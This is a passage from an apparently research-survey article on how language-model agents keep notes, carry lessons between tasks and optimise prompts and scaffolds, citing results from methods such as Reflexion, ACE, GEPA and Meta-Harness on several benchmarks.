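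The memory agent also requires extra calls to an expensive model at every step. Wu and colleagues compare it with the working agent alone, which had no extra computation, so part of the gain may be achievable at lower cost. They tried to reduce the cost by using a small open model, Qwen3.5-27B, as the memory agent for a larger Qwen model. Without training, the small model lowered the average reward on a set of command-line tasks from 0.709 to 0.693. After training on examples from the prompted memory agent and then on task results, it raised the reward to 0.734. The trained model also helped the larger model solve about three more of the 85 Terminal-Bench tasks. A model evidently needs some skill to take useful notes for another, including judging when to stay silent.

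### A guess filed under "confirmed mechanics"

Notes can do lasting damage when an agent writes down a guess and later reads it as a fact. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes such a case in the games with undisclosed rules mentioned earlier. The paper's first agent kept its memory as prose and repeatedly condensed it, reducing 2,416 entries to 106. It saw a bar on the screen and inferred that it had a limited number of moves. It recorded this guess under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as established from then on.

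The unedited record of the game would have shown a bar that changed as the agent moved, which could have other explanations. The note contained only the conclusion, under a heading that discouraged further checks. A belief like this can also persist because an agent that thinks its moves are limited will avoid long experiments, including any that might prove it wrong.

The researchers concluded that prose had two weaknesses. Summarising it loses information, and nobody can run a sentence to see whether it is true. They therefore switched to a design in which the agent writes its rules as Python programs. The scaffold saves every action and every resulting screen in a log file, and the agent can test a rule on everything that has happened so far:

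```
for before, action, after in log:
    if predict(before, action) != after:
        print("the rule is wrong here")
```

If the agent had written its idea about the move budget as a program of this kind, it could have compared the predictions with the recorded game. Such tests are also free, because the benchmark counts only the actions that the agent takes in the game. (A later section deals with full logs as a form of memory.)

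With this design, Claude Opus 5 cleared between 179 and 183 of the 183 levels in three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared 116, and a small Qwen model cleared between 34 and 42. These results don't show how much the switch to code contributed, because the researchers didn't test the prose design under the same conditions. The main evidence for code comes from tracing individual beliefs through the agents' files.

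The old problem persisted in the notes that the agents still kept in prose, where they added corrections without removing the claims they had corrected. In one game, an agent first described the player's piece as two cells wide, then declared this wrong in a section headed "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION", and 80 actions later restored the original description. Both versions remained in the file, 65 lines apart, with neither marked as withdrawn. The agent could cope with such contradictions because it could always consult the log, but with only its notes it would have had to guess which version was right.

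Code did not prevent a different error, in which a belief is true on one level and false on the next. In the game m0r0, the action that brings two markers together changes direction between levels. All three Opus 5 runs assumed that the direction from level 4 still applied in level 5, where it was wrong. No test against the log of level 4 could have revealed this error, because the rule was correct there.

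In two of the runs, the agent then rewrote the program so that it had to supply the direction as an input each time. On level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it only changed the stored value, carried it into level 6 and failed again. In all three runs, the agent's prose notes stated the direction for each level as a fact and never listed it as something to check when a new level began.

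## Lessons carried from one task to the next

A note for the current task can be very specific, but a note for a later task helps only if the two tasks have something in common and the scaffold shows the model the note at the right time. Since 2023, researchers have developed several methods for writing such notes automatically. The methods differ mainly in what the notes contain and how they evaluate each attempt.

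### From post-mortems to routines

In Reflexion, a 2023 method, an agent comments on its own failures. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator, which can be a model or a simple rule, judges the attempt. If the attempt fails, a model uses the log and the verdict to write a short post-mortem, which the scaffold adds to the prompt for the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues usually kept only one to three post-mortems so that the prompt would fit in the context window.

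Reflexion tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. Agents often failed because they carried on for many steps as if they were holding an object they had never picked up. Over about 12 rounds of attempts, the agent that wrote post-mortems completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that started again after each failure without writing one stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

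In a separate test on 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, seeing the last attempt in full helped the agent, and writing a post-mortem as well added another 8 percentage points. But a program checked each answer against the correct one between attempts, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. An agent that answers a new question for a user isn't told whether its answer is right.

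Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, carried notes from one problem to different ones. In the basic version, the model answers a question with its notes in the prompt, and a second call, the curator, then rewrites the notes:

```
answer = generate(question, notes)
notes  = curate(notes, question, answer)
```

Du's general update rule, from the first section, also includes feedback and a score, but the curator gets neither, so it has to judge whether the answer was right. A second version finds the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, updates the notes, and then answers. The table gives this version's accuracy. The middle column shows the accuracy with the same instructions but with the notes always empty, which separates the effect of the notes from that of a better prompt.

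| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | New prompt, empty notes | New prompt with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 19.0% | 99.0% |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Balancing equations | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| AIME maths exams, 2020–24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| Graduate-level science | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 60.1% | 68.7% |
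| Engineering questions | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 51.6% | 51.2% |

In the Game of 24, the player must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Early in the series of puzzles, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination. Once the program was in the notes, the model could reuse it for almost every later puzzle. The method can preserve only ideas the model has already come up with, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code, so its notes never contained a program and its score hardly changed.

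On the AIME exams, 23 of the 34 points gained came from the new prompt alone. Notes also increased token use. On the 2024 exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 494 tokens per question with empty notes and 1,035 with the version in the table. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 16.7% on that exam with an ordinary prompt and 13.3% with notes, a difference of one question out of 30. Suzgun and colleagues attribute such results partly to small models producing too few correct solutions to have much worth storing.

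Agents that operate websites need a different kind of lesson, because much of their work is repeated sequences of clicks. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) extracts these sequences from earlier attempts and stores them as routines. From a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon, for example, the model extracts the routine for finding a product and replaces "dry cat food" with `{product-name}`. Each routine has a short description and a list of steps, and each step gives the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and the action. Routines can also build on one another. An agent that has learned to find a place on a map by name can later use those steps in a routine for finding the place's postcode.

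With GPT-4, the new agent solved 35.5% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 23.5% for BrowserGym, the best earlier agent without routines written by people. The gain may be larger than these 12 points, since BrowserGym solved only 15.0% when it read web pages in the same format as the new agent. WebArena generates many of its tasks from shared templates, so a routine from one task may fit the next almost exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with one task from each template. The new agent solved 33.2% of these 197 tasks, and BrowserGym solved 20.5% in the matching format. The gain over BrowserGym in that format fell from 20.5 to 12.7 points, which suggests that near-repeats contributed to the first result, although the agent also had fewer tasks to learn from.

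*ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a method that learns from both successes and failures and stores general strategies. The agent also attempts a task several times, because comparing good and bad attempts can show what made the difference. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), ReasoningBank's store grows quickly with experience and adds many tokens to the prompt, whereas the workflow method's store grows only when the agent meets a new kind of procedure. When Ye and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, they found only a small and statistically insignificant gain, and a loss when they shuffled the tasks.

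### ACE and the playbook that collapsed

A curator that rewrites all its notes after every question can lose them in a single step. *Agentic Context Engineering* gives an example from AppWorld, the test with simulated apps, where an agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. Suzgun and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem, in which the model wrote a phrase such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the old notes.

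ACE, the method in *Agentic Context Engineering*, avoids this by never asking the model to rewrite the whole file. The file, which the paper calls a playbook, is a list of separate entries. For the database from the first section, an entry might look like this:

```
[db-014]  helpful: 6  harmful: 1
Electronics prices are in cents. Divide by 100 before comparing
them with prices for office products.
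```

An update takes four steps:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the log of the attempt, along with any test results or correct answers, and works out what went right or wrong. It can revise its analysis up to five times.
3. The curator turns the analysis into a few new or corrected entries.
4. Ordinary code adds the new entries to the list, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates.

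The first three roles can use the same model. The last step involves no language model, so the wording of an entry about electronics prices doesn't change when the agent learns something about musical instruments. A developer can build the playbook beforehand by going through training tasks up to five times, or let the agent extend it as it works.

In the earlier AppWorld results, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% with access to correct answers and to 57.2% without it. A prompt filled with worked examples reached only 46.0%. With a playbook built on training tasks, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 85.5% on financial calculations and from 75.2% to 90.2% on medical diagnosis. On database queries it rose from 47.8% to 52.9%, barely more than the 52.2% reached by GEPA, a prompt optimiser that the next section covers. ACE depends on the model's ability to analyse its own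 attempts, and the weaker Llama-3.3-70B gained only 2.4 points on the financial labelling test.

The collapse is a single example, but the paper also includes a controlled comparison. On AppWorld's 168 standard tasks, the agent completed 107 without a playbook, 113 when ACE rewrote the whole playbook each time and 128 when it made small additions. The 15-task difference between rewriting and adding is well above the five or so that Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise on this benchmark. The reflector and repeated passes through the training tasks mattered less. A version without them still gained 12.7 points on average, compared with 17.0 for the full method.

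Small additions could also let errors accumulate. To test this, the researchers told the reflector to give harmful advice at regular intervals on the financial labelling test. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful advice, 76.1% with harmful advice at every fifth step and 66.7% with it at every step, compared with 70.7% for the model without a playbook. The good entries evidently outweighed the bad ones when the advice was harmful only at every fifth step. Unintentional mistakes may be harder to filter out than deliberately harmful advice, though, because they look more like good advice.

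A long playbook also makes each task more expensive. On AppWorld, the agent read 366,000 input tokens per task with ACE and 172,000 without it. Caching cut ACE's input cost by 83%, but it would also reduce the cost of a plain agent.

As an alternative to ACE's division of labour, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a method in which an agent improves its own procedure for writing notes. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The method reached higher accuracy than ACE on training tasks with 4.8 times fewer trial runs, though this doesn't guarantee better results on new tasks.

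### Which methods saw correct answers

Much of the difference between these results may come from the feedback that each method received:

| Method | What it stores | Feedback on an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Comments on failures | Wikipedia questions: a comparison with the correct answer. ALFWorld: a verdict from a simple rule or a model |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Strategies and code | None beyond the model's own judgement |
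| Agent Workflow Memory | Routines for websites | WebArena: a verdict from a model. Mind2Web, another web test: annotated examples in one version |
| ReasoningBank | General strategies | A classification as success or failure |
| ACE | A list of short lessons | Correct answers in some tests, and in others only the results of running code or the model's own judgement |

A model can wrongly judge that a task succeeded, and Agent Workflow Memory then stores a routine that doesn't work. Feedback from running code is more reliable. This may be why ACE, when it had no correct answers to learn from, did almost as well on AppWorld as it did with them, but did worse than the plain model on one financial test.

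### Puzzles that come back

The tests so far don't clearly separate remembering a solution from becoming a better solver. For example, the same program solves every Game of 24 puzzle, so an agent can succeed by remembering it. Continual-ARC, the benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles from the section on measurement, tests the two separately. It has 200 puzzles based on 25 hidden rules, which recur with new grids. Worked examples and wrong guesses count against the agent, and after each guess it learns only whether the guess was correct.

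The rules appear in bursts, with about four active at any time. New ones keep arriving until the 97th puzzle, and a rule can disappear for as many as 141 puzzles before it returns. A label on each puzzle identifies its rule, so the agent doesn't have to recognise it from the grid. The scaffold opens a new conversation for each puzzle and tells the agent that puzzles will return with new inputs. After the final verdict, the agent gets one more turn in which it can save notes.

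The table shows the results of the two tests that Lenton and colleagues ran after the series, one on known rules and one on 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Each figure is the share of the reset run's spending that the system saved, so a negative number means it spent more than it did with its memory wiped. All the results use the prime-agent harness, and each comes from one run through the 200 puzzles.

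| What the system carries over | Qwen3.5-9B, known rules | Qwen3.5-9B, unfamiliar rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, known rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples, replayed for free | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| One stored program per rule | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Notes, harness as shipped | −1% | −1% | 12% | 0% |
| Notes, after a request to save more | 2% | 0% | 26% | −3% |
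| Notes, with expert guidance | 3% | −1% | 74% | 7% |
| Changed weights | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

Replaying old examples worked better than the harness's own notes with both models. GLM-5.3 Flash did better when Lenton and colleagues repeated the series, saving 25% on known rules over three runs, but replaying examples saved about twice as much. They also tested GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent and two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw. None of the three saved a measurable amount as shipped.

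The stored-program method has the model write a Python program that turns the input grid into the output. If the program reproduces all the examples so far, the scaffold saves it and runs it first when the rule returns. Part of the method's benefit comes from checking the programs rather than storing them. On known rules, GLM-5.3 Flash used 39% of its budget in the basic loop, 19% when the scaffold checked its programs against the examples but saved none, and under 4% when the scaffold also saved them.

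### Why the harnesses' notes failed

Lenton and colleagues read the saved files and logs to find out what had gone wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash had written good notes, but prime-agent seldom showed them to it again. The model had saved 106 entries, including descriptions of all 25 rules, but prime-agent showed at most six at the start of each conversation and chose them before the puzzle was known. Rules that the model already had notes on came up again 154 times, and prime-agent showed the relevant note in only 40 of those cases.

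On those 40 returns, the agent solved every puzzle and spent 10.6% of its budget. On the other 114 it spent 23.7%, close to the 24.7% it spent on returning rules when its memory was wiped. The harness didn't select the 40 at random, so some of the difference may be because those puzzles were easier, but retrieval was a large part of the problem. The agent could also search its notes, and did so on 43 of the 154 returns.

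With GPT-6 Luna, the same harness kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Prime-agent discards a note at the end of a conversation unless the agent marks it as global. The instructions included this rule, but the agent never saved a global note in 600 conversations.

Hermes-agent had the opposite problem, because its notes reached the model on almost every return but contained mostly general advice. The notes may even have displaced useful work, since at high reasoning effort the agent ran code about twice per puzzle with them and more than eight times without them. Openclaw moves a memory into its permanent file only after the agent has searched for it several times with different queries. The agent rarely searched, so openclaw never moved a memory there.

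None of the three harnesses kept the worked examples that the agent had paid for, so Lenton and colleagues added a message after each puzzle asking the agent to store anything that might help later. With GPT-6 Luna at high effort, prime-agent then saved 42% on known rules, but the other two harnesses still showed no clear gain. Openclaw's agent wrote 47 to 84 notes in each series, many named after a particular puzzle, but almost never opened them when the puzzle returned.

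The agents then received expert guidance, which told them to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it in a named folder and look there first when the rule came up again. With this guidance, GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74%, and GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% in the three harnesses. So the harnesses could store and reuse solutions. But the guidance essentially described the stored-program method in words, so people, not the agents, had worked out what was worth keeping.

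Qwen3.5-9B didn't benefit from the guidance alone, so Lenton and colleagues had the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash play the whole series and write its notes. When only GLM had the guidance, Qwen saved 1% on known rules. In the last 50 puzzles, it opened the right program only seven times, although GLM had prepared one for every rule. When both models had the guidance, Qwen opened a program 30 times and saved 34%. It sometimes failed even with a correct program, in two cases because it had copied the input grid incorrectly.

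A final version put all 71 of GLM's saved files, about 89,000 tokens, into every prompt, and Qwen then saved 64%. The files had already contained most of what Qwen needed. ACE may have done well on AppWorld partly because its agent has the playbook in the prompt and doesn't have to look for a file.

### Unfamiliar rules and changed weights

Even with all of GLM's files in the prompt, Qwen saved only 2% on unfamiliar rules, which is indistinguishable from zero. A program that solves one puzzle rarely solves another. Among the harnesses' own notes, only those from GLM-5.3 Flash in prime-agent as shipped produced a clear saving, which was 8% when Lenton and colleagues combined three runs and many repeats of the test.

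In principle, notes could still help, because the puzzles are built from common operations such as moving or filling shapes. Lenton and colleagues told GLM-5.3 Flash to collect these operations as small reusable functions. The model stored 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs just called one function that contained the complete solution, and only one function appeared in two programs. They then gave the model 131 suitable functions. It used them in fewer than a tenth of its attempts, and its spending did not fall. Most of its spending on unfamiliar puzzles went on worked examples, which the agent needs to find the rule however many functions it has.

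Training worked better. After each puzzle, GLM-5.3 Flash gave its own reply to every situation that Qwen3.5-9B had met, and a training program adjusted Qwen's weights to make similar replies more likely. GLM had a page of advice on how to play, which Qwen never saw. After training, Qwen saved 57% on known rules and 29% on unfamiliar ones. It solved between 47 and 52 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in each round of testing, compared with between 13 and 26 before training.

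Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen did worse in prime-agent than in the basic loop, often because it failed to write its action in a readable form. On unfamiliar puzzles, it used about 85% of its budget in the harness and 73% in the basic loop. After training, it used 60% in the harness, which is 29% less than before training but only about 17% less than in the basic loop. No version of the notes gave Qwen a comparable improvement.

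The advice GLM had read also accounts for some of the gain. Untrained Qwen saved 9% on unfamiliar rules when it received the same page in its prompt. The stronger teacher alone doesn't explain the rest, because the notes GLM wrote for Qwen didn't help with unfamiliar rules.

Training required far more data and computation than writing notes. It used about 21,000 replies from GLM, totalling 21 million tokens, and 263 GPU hours, at an estimated cost of $1,250. More varied experience increased the saving on unfamiliar rules, from 29% to 40% when Qwen learned from two users with 50 rules between them.

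The method also needs a stronger model whose reasoning is available to copy. Lenton and colleagues tried two other kinds of training, and neither worked reliably. Training only on the games Qwen won stalled after a few early wins, and the other kind often left Qwen worse than before. The result therefore shows that one form of training can teach a small model something that notes did not, but not that changing the weights is better in general.

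### How far the puzzle results apply

Most of these runs used relatively small models on the easiest of the benchmark's three puzzle sets. Lenton and colleagues also ran some early tests on the harder sets with a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, though in effect at low reasoning effort. On the second set, stored programs saved 92% on known rules and expert guidance saved 66%, but prime-agent's notes as shipped saved nothing. No method helped on unfamiliar rules.

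The third set consists of small games. In prime-agent, Kimi solved 65.8% of the levels whether it kept its notes or had its memory wiped, compared with 25.8% in the basic loop. This large improvement came from how the harness let the model play rather than from memory.

Puzzles also differ from the office and programming work for which people built these harnesses. General advice on how to work may help more with that work than in a test where one short program solves every version of a puzzle. The test also simplifies the task by labelling each puzzle, whereas an agent at work has to recognise for itself that a task resembles an earlier one.

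Lenton's employer, Unify, builds agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in how other companies' harnesses perform. None of the three harnesses is Unify's own, and the researchers have released their code and records so that the harnesses' makers can check the configurations. Several of prime-agent's built-in tools, including one for reviewing and updating its notes, failed to load in the main runs. When Lenton and colleagues repeated some of the series with those tools working, neither Qwen3.5-9B nor GLM-5.3 Flash did significantly better.

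## Optimising the prompt from one run to the next

In Continual-ARC, the agents' notes led to much larger savings once people told the agents what to store. Prompt optimisation tries to find such instructions automatically by revising the standing prompt, as `improve` does in the ten-line program from the first section. An optimiser tests a new prompt on several tasks before adopting it, whereas ACE adds a lesson to its playbook and then counts how often the lesson helped.

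### The problem and the general method

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, define the problem for agents with any number of prompts. For a single prompt *p*, it becomes:

```
choose p to maximise   E[ score(agent(x, p)) ]   for tasks x drawn from T
subject to             number of runs ≤ B
```

*T* is the range of tasks the agent may face, and E is the average over that range. A run is one attempt at one task, including the scoring. The model's weights stay fixed. The budget *B* matters because each run takes time and money. Nobody can measure the average over all possible tasks, so an optimiser must estimate it from a small sample, and many of its failures come from that estimate.

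*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which uses three separate sets of examples:

1. Run the model with the current prompt on the training set and score the answers.
2. Give a second model the prompt and the failed examples, and ask it for several revised prompts.
3. Score the revised prompts on the validation set and keep the best.
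4. Repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Score the final prompt once on the test set, which has played no part in the search.

Suppose a developer wants a standing prompt for agents that answer questions about databases. The training and validation sets have 24 questions each, all about the product-review database from the first section. The test set has 120 questions about other databases. Prompt A, the starting point, is "Answer the question. You can run SQL queries." The agent often mistakes cents for dollars, so the optimiser proposes two additions. Prompt B adds "Check the units of a column before you use it." Prompt C adds "Electronics prices are in cents, and `vrf` = 1 marks a verified purchase." The results might look like this:

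| Prompt | Validation: correct out of 24 | Test: correct out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (50%) | 60 (50%) |
| B | 16 (67%) | 75 (63%) |
| C | 18 (75%) | 58 (48%) |

The optimiser picks C because the validation questions are about the same database as the training questions. The test shows that C is useless on other databases. If the developer now switches to B, they have used the test set to choose a prompt, and they need new questions to get an unbiased estimate of B's performance. A better validation set would have covered several databases.

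The validation set is also too small to separate B from C. With 24 questions and a true success rate of 67%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, which is more than the two-question difference between B and C. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports a real case in which two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones.

### Optimisers before GEPA

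In OPRO, a method from 2023, a model receives earlier prompts with their scores and tries to write a better one. It can see that a prompt scored 62%, for example, but not what went wrong in the other 38% of cases. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one OPRO evaluation produces only about 2,000 tokens of information for the search.

DSPy is a programming framework that treats an agent as a program made up of several model calls and optimises their prompts together. Its optimiser MIPROv2 searches for instructions and worked examples at the same time. In Agrawal and colleagues' set-up, it proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples taken from successful runs. It then chooses which combinations to try next using a statistical model of the scores so far. The examples can make its prompts up to nine times as long as those GEPA produces.

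### How GEPA uses the logs

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the optimiser much more to work with. It keeps a pool of prompts, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs the agent on three training tasks.
2. A model reads the logs, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler, and rewrites the prompt. If the agent uses several prompts, the model changes one at a time.
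3. The agent tries the same three tasks with the new prompt. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the prompt.
4. If the score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

Agrawal and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. The starting prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query based on the question and a summary of the first results. The final prompt included an explanation that the first search often covers only part of the question, and an instruction to search for the missing part. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

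GEPA sometimes builds on a prompt that doesn't have the best average. Suppose prompt P solves only validation question 2, prompt Q solves questions 1 to 3, and prompt R solves only question 4. GEPA sets P aside, because Q does at least as well on every question. It then picks Q with probability three quarters and R with probability one quarter, in proportion to the number of questions on which each is best. A search that always picked the best average would keep revising Q and never build on what helped R solve question 4.

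On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the four best. But *GEPA-Curator* (2026) found little difference between GEPA with and without the rule and adopted the simpler version, so the advantage may depend on the task or the model.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

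Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and makes the outputs of the better attempts more likely. The table gives the test scores with Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 runs on each task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's budget in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
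| HoVer: finding the documents needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: keeping private data from an outside model | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025: a mathematics exam | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

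GEPA scored six points higher than GRPO on average with about a sixth of the runs. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" runs counts only the 678 runs before GEPA found its best IFBench prompt. GEPA used most of its runs to score prompts on the validation set and needed only 79 to 737 training runs to reach its best results.

Nearly two thirds of GEPA's total improvement came from HotpotQA and HoVer. On both tasks, the written feedback named the documents that the agent had failed to find. GRPO learns from the score alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of changing text from the benefit of better feedback. GRPO did better than GEPA on the AIME exam. Agrawal and colleagues used a form of GRPO that needs less compute because it trains only a small number of added weights, but GEPA had a similar lead over GRPO that trained all the weights on a version of HoVer.

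GEPA also works with models whose weights the user cannot change. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7. The GEPA searches on all six tasks cost $86.

### Later tests of GEPA

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tested GEPA with a newer model and a much stricter split. Their agent, which runs on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A wrong answer scores zero, and a right answer scores up to 1, depending on whether the links work and the cited pages support the claims. GEPA had 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 240 runs. The test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics that did not appear in the other two sets.

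In the main search, GEPA raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874 but the test score only from 0.702 to 0.781, so the validation gain was more than twice the test gain. The agent did better on 287 test tasks and worse on 147. Over three separate searches, the average test gain was 0.107, and each gain was statistically significant.

Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were answers to training questions. GEPA's standard instructions encourage this by telling the rewriting model to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt. The copied answers didn't raise the score even on the questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap between validation and test scores came from picking the best of seven prompts on a small and noisily graded set. If seven equally good prompts each have an independent random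 error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 13.5 points better than it is, on average.

In these experiments, GEPA normally received a separate comment on each part of the score, such as broken links or unsupported claims. When it received only a single number, the prompts it produced did worse than the starting prompt on new topics. This supports GEPA's central idea, that an optimiser needs feedback that explains why an attempt failed. A short prompt that people wrote from GEPA's discoveries achieved most of GEPA's gain, so part of a search's value may be in showing developers what to write.

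A good starting prompt leaves less to gain. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) used GEPA for choosing which studies to include in a research review. The carefully structured starting prompt already had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.840. In one setting, GEPA raised it by 0.008 on average over five splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.008. (The next section covers GEPA's use as a partial repair for faulty memory.)

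### Searching over the scaffold's code

Only code can guarantee that an agent keeps its history short, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore extend the search to the whole scaffold with Meta-Harness. Each candidate is a Python program that determines what to store, retrieve and show the model. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, writes the new candidates. It uses ordinary commands to search a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of all earlier candidates. Meta-Harness typically tests about 60 programs over 20 rounds, and on the most demanding task Claude Code opened a median of 82 files per round.

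In one experiment, the search was for a scaffold that helps GPT-OSS-120B learn to classify texts from labelled examples. The best program averaged 48.6% accuracy on test data from three datasets, compared with 40.9% for ACE. It added 11,400 tokens to the prompt, while ACE added 50,800. Much of the gain in accuracy came from predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where the program scored 45% and ACE 29%. On a chemistry dataset, ACE was slightly ahead. On nine datasets not used in the search, the program averaged 73.1%, ACE 70.2% and a plain prompt with 32 examples 69.6%.

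Lee and colleagues then restricted what Claude Code could read about earlier candidates. They measured these accuracies on the data used for the search, so the figures would probably be lower on new data.

| Available information | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries of the logs | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

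The summaries added almost nothing, perhaps because they left out the details needed to trace a failure to a particular line of code.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best program solved 76.4% of the 89 tasks with Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, a hand-made scaffold that was one of the search's starting points, solved 74.7%. The difference is one or two tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. They checked the code for material specific to individual tasks, but this check cannot rule out that the search selected a program that scored well by luck. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that automatic changes to a coding agent's scaffold raised its score on the same benchmark by more, from 69.7% to 77.0%.

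Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, 2026) tested what happens when new tasks arrive after a search. Each optimiser first improved a GPT-5.5 agent on one set of hard Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers then tested the agent on those tasks plus a new set, ran a second search on both sets and tested it again. The figures are pass rates, with two attempts at each task.

| Optimiser | Old tasks, after first search | Old and new tasks, before second search | Old and new tasks, after second search |
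|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first search and 195 after the second, mostly through lessons named after individual tasks. Meta-Harness made more general changes, such as better detection of when a command has finished, and these helped with the new tasks. RELAI-VCL rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do.

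The percentages are consistent with only 24 attempts at the old tasks and 44 at both sets together, so GEPA scored below the unoptimised agent by a single attempt. But if GEPA's score on the old tasks stayed the same, the agent passed 7 of 20 attempts at the new tasks with GEPA's prompt and 10 without it. RELAI-VCL also belongs to the researchers' company. The experiment is better evidence for testing optimised agents on new tasks than for ranking the optimisers.

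### Instruction files for coding agents

Many programmers write standing prompts for coding agents by hand, in a file called `AGENTS.md`, or `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. The file describes how a project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one, and several coding agents offer a command that generates it.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help, using four pairs of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite come from well-known projects without such files, so the agents wrote their own. To compare these with human-written files, the researchers built CtxBench, which has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already added such a file. The table compares each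 kind of file with having none, averaged over the four pairs.

| File | Tasks | Change in success, in points | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written | CtxBench | −2 | 0.37 | +23% |
| Human-written | CtxBench | +2.4 | 0.21 | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. The human-written files did better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but that is weak evidence from one of four comparisons.

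The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner, and GPT-5.1 mini spent extra steps searching for an instruction file that was already in its prompt. Having a stronger model write the files didn't help consistently, since success rose by 2 points on SWE-bench Lite and fell by 3 on CtxBench.

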